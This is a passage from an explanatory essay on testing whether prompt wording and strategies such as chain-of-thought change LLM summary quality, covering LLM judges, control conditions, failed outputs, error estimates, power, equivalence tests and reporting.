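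### Why summaries are harder to settle

Judging answers in Hua and colleagues' study was easier than judging summaries, because their judge always had the correct answer for comparison. It only had to match answers that mean the same thing, such as "fifty years" and "50 years". A 300-word summary of the inquiry report has no single correct answer, since several quite different summaries could be good.

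Their closest test to the official's task was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about whole novels and film scripts. The inputs were too long for some of the models. Although the answers were only a few words long, the human annotators agreed with each other and with the judge less often than on any other benchmark. About a third of the questions had answers that were right with some wordings and wrong with others.

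Part of the argument applies to summaries. A change in prompt wording that makes a summary longer but equally good can change the summary's ROUGE score, much as a rigid scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong.

Replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge may create the opposite problem. If the judge scored as generously as G-Eval did in Yuan and Zhang's study, faithfulness scores would show very little prompt sensitivity, even if some wordings led to more errors.

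The wording of the judge's own prompt can also change the results. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 different wordings of the instructions for judging four models of similar ability, and estimated that 36% of the wordings changed the models' ranking. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports a similar problem when Gemma 3 rated research papers from their titles and abstracts. The correlation between its scores and the ratings used as the standard ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 across several equivalent prompts.

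Judges can give different verdicts even when their instructions stay the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of a judge's disagreement comes from changes in wording. In a test of summary prompts, the experimenter should therefore keep the judge's instructions fixed and have it score some summaries more than once.

Finally, a plain request for a summary is underspecified, so "Summarise this report" might produce a chronology, while "Give an overview of this report" might produce a list of themes. If adding the same requirements to both prompts closes the gap between their scores, the missing information probably caused it.

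### Measurements on newer models

On short tasks, simple format changes now seem to matter less on average than the choice of strategy. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models, five of them from late 2024 or 2025, on seven benchmarks, mostly exam questions and medical tasks. Putting the standard instruction into a different prompt format raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 61.4%. Adding chain-of-thought raised it to 66.2%, and adding automatic prompt optimisation raised it only to 66.3%.

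Individual results varied much more. The new format raised Llama 3.3's accuracy on GPQA from 40.4% to 55.8%, but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's on GSM8K from 84.0% to 77.3%. The only reasoning model, o3 Mini, went from 70.9% to 73.2% with the new format and then to 72.7% with chain-of-thought, so asking for steps did not help it.

Other results suggest that many rewordings have little effect. The 262 reworded prompts in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* produced no statistically reliable change in the decisions of four models, but the study measured which option the models chose, not how well they wrote. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) varied the prompts for several tasks on academic papers, and the result changed by less than 5% in 39 of 58 checks. Paraphrasing the prompt or making it more or less specific had larger effects than the other changes.

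The most relevant evidence on summaries comes from a benchmark for the German public sector. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, ranked 15 models on summaries of EU legal texts with three versions of the prompt. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.683. If there were no ties, about 16% of the pairs changed order between two prompts:

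(1 − 0.683) / 2 ≈ 0.16

The 15 models form 105 pairs, so about 17 pairs switched order. The broad groups of stronger and weaker models stayed the same. A department could therefore use such a ranking to rule out the weakest models, but not to choose between two neighbours. More specific prompts also raised all the scores, so the three versions probably differed in how much information they gave about the task. The result doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

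The same is true of the minimal and detailed prompts that Liu and colleagues compared. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.3 or 0.7 with the detailed prompt, the human summaries' win rates changed by no more than 0.03. The two prompts differed by more than that on every quality. All of these differences are small for a sample of 120 documents.

None of these experiments shows how much rewording a request changes the quality of a summary of a 60,000-token report. Current models may well handle paraphrases better than Llama 2 did, but wording can affect more choices in a long summary, such as which findings to include and how much space to give each one.

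### One prompt, the average or the best

Because scores depend on wording, "How good is this model?" can refer to three different quantities:

- its performance with one fixed prompt
- its average over reasonable wordings
- its best result after someone has tuned the prompt

In the invented table, model B comes first when every model uses wording 1, with a score of 70. Model A has the highest average, at 60. If each model gets its own best wording, B leads again, 70 to 62. A real model's scores can vary even more across wordings. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best wording but averaged 17% across wordings.

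The right measure for choosing a product depends on who will write the prompts. If a department must use a supplier's built-in prompt, it should test the models with that prompt. If its developers will write one prompt for thousands of reports, they should tune a prompt for each model and compare the best results. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend checking the chosen prompt on new examples. Each model should also get a similar amount of tuning, or one may score higher because developers spent more effort on its prompt.

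If hundreds of officials will type their own requests, the average and the low end of the scores are more useful. Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile, the score that 95% of wordings exceed, to estimate what people inexperienced in prompting might get. By that standard, a department would probably prefer model A to model B, whose score falls to 46 with an unlucky wording.

A general ranking of models should usually use each model's average score across reasonable prompt wordings. Giving every model the same single prompt may favour one by accident. Sclar and colleagues found that formats that worked well for one model often worked less well for another. Giving each model its best prompt measures what experts can achieve rather than what most users will see.

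A test of dangerous capabilities should use the best result after tuning the prompt, because its purpose is to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon. If a model gives usable instructions with only one of 100 wordings, its average success rate is 1%, but a person who finds that wording can use it every time.

Polo and colleagues describe the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. For a dangerous capability, even that standard is too low, because in this example the model would still score zero at the 95th percentile. Testers need to search for wording that works and use other methods such as worked examples, tools and repeated attempts. Even if they find nothing, the model may still have the capability, because someone with more time or skill could find a prompt they missed.

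## How to test whether a prompt strategy matters

A test of a language model is an experiment, although researchers often report only the score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A different sample would have given a different score, so researchers also need to estimate how much of a result could be due to chance.

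The same applies to a test of prompts. Suppose the official's department expects to summarise many long reports and wants to know whether chain-of-thought is worth using. Trying it on the hospital inquiry would not settle the matter, because an improvement on one report may not carry over to the next. The department could run an experiment in these steps:

1. Decide on the smallest difference that would matter.
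2. Collect reports, and divide them into a tuning set and a test set.
3. Write several wordings of each strategy, and of control prompts that rule out other explanations.
4. Improve the prompts on the tuning set, then stop changing them.
5. Run every strategy on every test report, with the same model and settings.
6. Look for failed outputs, then have people or LLM judges score the summaries without knowing which prompt produced them.
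7. Calculate the difference in score for each report, average the differences and estimate the error.

### The smallest difference that matters

An experiment with enough documents can detect a difference too small for any reader to notice, so the department needs to decide in advance how large a difference would justify changing its prompt.

Medicine has the same problem. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of people rating their lower back pain on a 100-millimetre scale. The smallest change that counts as important is 9 millimetres, because that is where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal".

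The department could do something similar by showing colleagues pairs of summaries with known ratings and asking whether either is better. If they start to notice a difference in faithfulness at about 0.3 points on a scale of 1 to 5 (an invented figure), a strategy that costs much more than the plain prompt might have to improve faithfulness by more than that.

### Reports, wordings and tuning

The choice of reports determines what the result applies to. In *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. The department needs the second because it wants to know about reports that nobody has written yet.

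There may not be 100 recent inquiries into hospitals. The department could add audits and accident investigations, but the result would then be about long official reports in general.

Asking more questions about each report is a poor substitute for more reports, because answers about the same text tend to be right or wrong together. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of one model's score was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

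The department might write five wordings for each strategy, preferably with different people writing them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all wordings to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring, so a wording that omits the 300-word limit would not qualify.

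The department can then improve the prompts on, say, 20 reports that it will not use in the test. Each strategy should get the same number of attempts. Separate reports are necessary because the best score in a group is usually partly luck. If ten prompts are equally good and each average has an independent random error of 0.1 points, the best of the ten will look about 0.15 points better than it is. That advantage should disappear on the test reports.

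Every strategy should run on the same test reports, so that the variation they share cancels out. Suppose that scores under each strategy have a standard deviation of 1.0 across reports, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.68. The variance of the difference on a single report is:

1.0² + 1.0² − 2 × 0.68 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.64

If the department used a separate set of reports for each strategy, the last term would be zero and the variance would be 2.0. The department would need about three times as many reports for each strategy to get the same precision.

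### Controls

The department can separate the main explanations for any improvement with four conditions:

| Condition | Instruction | What comparing it with chain-of-thought shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | "Summarise this report in 300 words." | The total effect of switching |
| Same requirements | The plain prompt, plus "Cover the main findings of every chapter. Include only claims that the report supports." | The effect of writing steps when both prompts give the same information |
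| Equal computation | The same-requirements prompt, run four times, with one draft selected | Whether the steps do better than other uses of the same number of tokens |
| Chain-of-thought | The same-requirements prompt, plus "First note the main findings of each chapter and the evidence for them. Then write the summary." | |

A longer prompt might also change the output just because it is longer. To rule this out, *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) includes a control prompt that is longer than the average strategy prompt but contains no strategy, along with five paraphrases of that control. An extra sentence or two probably matters less when the context window also holds a 60,000-token report.

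The control with the best evidence is comparing strategies at equal computation. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested methods such as planning, self-criticism and debate on three small Qwen2.5 models, using 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. He counted every token a method generated, then compared the method with self-consistency (taking the most common of several answers) at the same token count. No method was reliably better than self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse.

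For the department, suppose that a 300-word summary takes 500 tokens and that chain-of-thought adds 1,500 tokens of notes. Four plain drafts would also total 2,000 tokens, but the model would have to process the report four times instead of once, so only the output is matched. With a reasoning model, the count should include its hidden reasoning.

With summaries, a person or a model has to choose among the four drafts, and poor choices would make this control too easy to beat. Mirzaei had each model pick the best of its own eight answers, then compared that pick with the most common answer among the eight. The most common answer did better by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 with the largest. If an LLM judge selects the drafts, a different judge or a person should score them.

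All final summaries should be about the same length. Since models often miss a requested length, the department could return any summary outside 270 to 330 words for revision, using the same revision instruction in every condition. The notes don't count towards the limit, but the program has to remove them before scoring.

### Failed and misread outputs

A failed output can look like a bad summary. If a failed output scores 1 and a normal one scores 4, a 10% failure rate for one strategy lowers its average by 0.3 points, which is the whole difference the department cares about.

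Failures often depend on the prompt. In a pilot for *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of search methods, a limit on output length cut off 50 to 53% of answers when the model received extra context and 38.6% when it did not. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% across all answers but 82.9% across the complete ones. The researchers discarded the whole pilot.

The prompt itself can cause scoring errors. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes prompts that used the placeholder "<answer>" to show where the answer should go. Models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of replacing it, and the scoring program marked those responses wrong. One badly specified prompt can also distort an estimate of prompt sensitivity. In Messing's test on multiple-choice questions, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses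 hit the output limit. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

A strategy may also fail to run. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model tries again if it marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked every answer correct, so it never tried again, and the method was the same as ordinary chain of thought.

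Before scoring, the department should count how many outputs in each condition are empty, incomplete or refusals. It should also check whether the chain-of-thought outputs contain notes and whether the plain ones contain unrequested notes. If the experiment's own token limit caused the failures, the department should raise the limit and rerun every condition. If users would see the same failures in practice, the score should include them. Deleting failed summaries can favour the strategy that fails on the hardest reports.

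### Blind scoring and checks on the judges

Raters who know which summaries came from the new prompt may expect them to be better. Liu and colleagues showed raters the summaries in random order and didn't tell them who or what had written each one. They also required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.7, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

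An LLM judge that compares two summaries should see them in both orders. When Zarei and colleagues made their judges choose a winner, swapping the order changed the result for up to 53% of pairs. They recommend also allowing the verdict "equal". Fang and colleagues accepted a verdict only if it was the same in both orders and otherwise recorded a tie.

LLM judges need testing before the department relies on them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends first checking whether a judge scores consistently when its instructions are reworded, and comparing its scores with people's only if it does. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between repeated runs with the same instructions shows only that the scores are stable for that one prompt and model.

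The department can also test the judge on cases with known results. It could add the false claim that the shortage had killed two patients to some accurate summaries and see whether their faithfulness scores fall. It could also compare the scores of two batches of summaries from the same prompt, which should show no real difference if the judge is good. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that uses both checks.

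Comparing the judge with human raters is the slowest part of the test. At 240 words a minute, a 35,000-word report takes almost two and a half hours to read, so 30 reports would take each rater more than 70 hours. It is most useful to compare the difference people find between two strategies with the difference the judge finds, because this can reveal the judge's bias towards one strategy, such as a preference for summaries written from notes.

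More reports would not correct such a bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds error that more test items cannot reduce. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The department should probably use two or three judges from different developers and average their scores.

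### Estimating the error

For two strategies, the approximate variance of the estimated difference is:

variance = s²/n + 2t²/k

- *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences between documents
- *n* is the number of documents
- *t* is the standard deviation between wordings of the same strategy
- *k* is the number of wordings per strategy

The 2 is there because both strategies have wordings that vary. The formula simplifies Messing's, which has separate terms for several other sources of error. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

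Suppose that *s* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.1 on the five-point scale. With 100 documents and five wordings:

standard error = √(0.8²/100 + 2 × 0.1²/5) = √(0.0064 + 0.0040) ≈ 0.10

| Documents | Wordings per strategy | Variance from documents | Variance from wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0200 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0200 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0064 | 0.0040 | 0.10 |

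Using four times as many documents barely reduces the standard error, because the variance from wordings stays at 0.0200. Even with unlimited documents, the standard error would be 0.14. Adding four more wordings per strategy reduces it much more.

An experiment with one wording per strategy also cannot measure *t*. Researchers would normally calculate its standard error as s/√n, which gives 0.08 for 100 documents and 0.04 for 400. If the two strategies were equally good on average, the researchers would still find a "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold about 33% of the time with 100 documents and 59% with 400. The two prompts really would differ, but because of their wording rather than their strategy.

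Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' responses. A 95% confidence interval should contain the correct value 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals he calculated from one judge and one prompt contained it 78% of the time.

The formula rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- The documents and wordings are independent random samples of the ones the department cares about. Five wordings by the same person may be too alike.
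- Scores vary equally between the wordings of both strategies, and the two sets of wordings have no sentences in common.
- A wording raises or lowers the scores of all documents by the same amount. In practice, one wording may suit accident investigations and another may suit audits.
- The judges' errors are random and do not favour either strategy.

The standard error is also less reliable in small experiments. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. With 100 reports, the department should be cautious about a barely significant result.

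The values of *s* and *t* should come from a pilot study that runs every wording on the same reports. If *t* is 0.02, one wording and 100 documents would give a standard error of about 0.08, and extra wordings would barely reduce it. The wording term can be left out if the department plans to use one particular prompt and only wants to know whether that prompt is better, but the result would then not apply to chain-of-thought in general.

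In the main test, the department could randomly assign each of a strategy's five wordings to 20 of the 100 reports, so that each report gets one wording of each strategy. By the formula, the standard error would still be 0.10. The four conditions would require eight readings of each report, because three conditions need one reading each and the equal-computation control needs five (four to write drafts and one to select among them). At 60,000 tokens per reading, the test would use 48 million tokens. Three judges who check every summary against its source would read another 72 million. Running all five wordings on every report would use five times as many tokens.

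### How many documents and runs?

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power. If the department ignores variation between wordings, Miller's formula for the number of documents needed to detect a difference of 0.1 becomes:

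n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / 0.1² ≈ 502

If *t* were 0.1, even that would not be enough. The department would need at least 16 wordings of each strategy, no matter how many documents it had. With 30 wordings, it would need about 1,050 documents.

Small differences are therefore very hard to confirm. Yuan and Zhang's raters scored the best of three drafts only 0.05 points higher on faithfulness than the plain prompt. Confirming a difference that small would take about 2,000 documents, under the same assumptions but without the wording term. The department's target is more realistic, since a test with 100 reports and five wordings can detect a difference of about 0.29.

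Repeated runs can reduce *s*, because part of the variation between documents is really variation between runs. Suppose that half of the 0.64 in *s*² comes from random differences between runs. If the department averages four runs of each prompt on each report, that half shrinks to a quarter of its size:

s² = 0.32 + 0.32/4 = 0.40

The number of documents needed to detect a difference of 0.1 falls from 502 to about 314. Even with unlimited runs it would be about 250, because the other half of the variance comes from real differences between reports.

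In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when two models answered the same questions, most of the noise in the comparison usually came from random variation between runs. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically had to differ by 11 points to be significantly different. Pairing the answers by question reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so variation between runs may account for a different share of the noise in ratings of summaries.

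If the model summarises each of 100 reports five times, the sample size is still 100, so the department should average the results of the five runs for each report before calculating *s*. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the results steadier, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

### Showing that two prompts are about equal

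A small experiment will often miss a real difference between prompts, so a non-significant result does not show that they are equally good. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that no test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can rule out effects large enough to matter.

To test whether the two strategies are equivalent, the department sets an equivalence margin of 0.3 points in either direction. It then tests whether the difference is above −0.3 and whether it is below +0.3. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely inside the margin.

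Together with the ordinary test for a difference, this gives four possible results. The figures in the table are invented.

| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.21 | No significant difference, and equivalent |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.61 | A significant difference, and not shown to be equivalent |
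| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.23 | A significant difference, but too small to matter |
| 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.19 to 0.43 | −0.14 to 0.38 | Undetermined |

Neither the top nor the bottom row shows a significant difference, but only the top row supports using the cheaper prompt. The department would get the bottom row's standard error of 0.16 with 100 reports and one wording.

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), for example, listeners rated two models on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.115 with a standard error of 0.069, so the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229. Because this interval was inside the margin of 0.25, the models counted as equivalent.

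Equivalence takes slightly more data than detection. If the true difference is zero, Lakens's formula for 80% power gives about 548 documents for a margin of 0.1:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.8² / 0.1² ≈ 548

This also leaves out variation between wordings. With a margin of 0.3, the department's 100 reports and five wordings are just enough.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose one wide enough to contain their interval. If they didn't set one, they can still report which effects the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from a demonstration of equivalence.

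Few researchers seem to set margins. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model (a version that needs less memory) was as good as the original. None included a numerical margin set in advance. Singh's formula for sample size, however, gives too few documents. For the department's margin of 0.1 it gives 396, but with that many the chance of passing both tests would be about 60%, not 80%.

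Two prompt strategies can also have equal average scores but differ greatly on individual documents. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 maths problems, and their scores differed by only 0.58 points. Yet 9.1% of the problems were solved only by one version and 8.5% only by the other.

The same could happen with prompts. If chain-of-thought improved 30 of the 100 summaries by one point and made another 30 worse by one point, the average difference would be zero. Some of those changes would be random, but the 30 better summaries might mostly come from reports whose chapters conflict. The department could test whether chain-of-thought also improves summaries of new reports with conflicting chapters.

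### More than one comparison

Four conditions form six pairs, and scoring four qualities for each pair gives 24 tests. If no prompt had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold would be 71%:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The department should therefore choose one main comparison in advance. The best choice is probably to compare the faithfulness of outputs from the chain-of-thought prompt and the same-requirements prompt, because this isolates the effect of writing out steps.

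For the other comparisons, a study can use Holm's correction. This sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first p-value is below its threshold but the second is above, so the procedure stops and only the first result counts as significant.

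Such corrections can change conclusions. Ten methods did reliably worse in Mirzaei's comparisons, but only two of those differences remained significant after a correction for all 36 tests. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) provides a single statistical model for comparing more than two conditions, which also accounts for grouped questions.

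### Reporting and retesting

The average scores alone would not let another department judge the result. Miller recommends giving the number of questions, the number of groups they come from, the paired difference, its standard error and a confidence interval. Singh adds the margin, the number of items needed for it, how often individual results changed and the output for every item. For a test of prompts, the report should also include:

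- the full text of every wording, and how much tuning each strategy had
- the exact model version, the date, the reasoning budget and the other settings
- the lengths of the documents and of the final summaries
- the number of tokens each strategy used
- the failed outputs in each condition, and what the researchers did about them
- how closely the judges agreed with people

Here is how the department's main results might look, again with invented numbers and a standard error of 0.10 in each row:

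| Comparison | Difference in faithfulness | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought against plain prompt | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.54 |
| Same requirements against plain prompt | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Chain-of-thought against same requirements | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 | −0.04 to 0.28 |
| Chain-of-thought against equal computation | −0.05 | −0.25 to 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.11 |

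Comparing the rows shows that two added sentences about the requirements probably produced most of the gain. With only the top row, the experiment would have looked like a success for chain-of-thought. The effect of writing steps is within the margin of 0.3, so the department could use the same-requirements prompt and save the extra tokens.

That conclusion would hold only for the model tested. When the supplier releases a new version, the department should repeat the main comparison with the same reports, prompt wordings and judges. If a judge has been replaced, the new judge should also rescore the old summaries, because otherwise a change in scoring could look like a change in the model.

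It takes more data to show that an effect has changed than to measure it once. If the effect has a standard error of 0.10 on each model and the errors are independent, the standard error of the change is:

√(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14

A fall from 0.38 to 0.12 would then be less than two standard errors and so not significant. Using the same reports and wordings both times should cancel some of the error. But if the department rewrites its prompts after seeing the results on the test reports, those reports become part of the tuning set, and the next test will need new ones.
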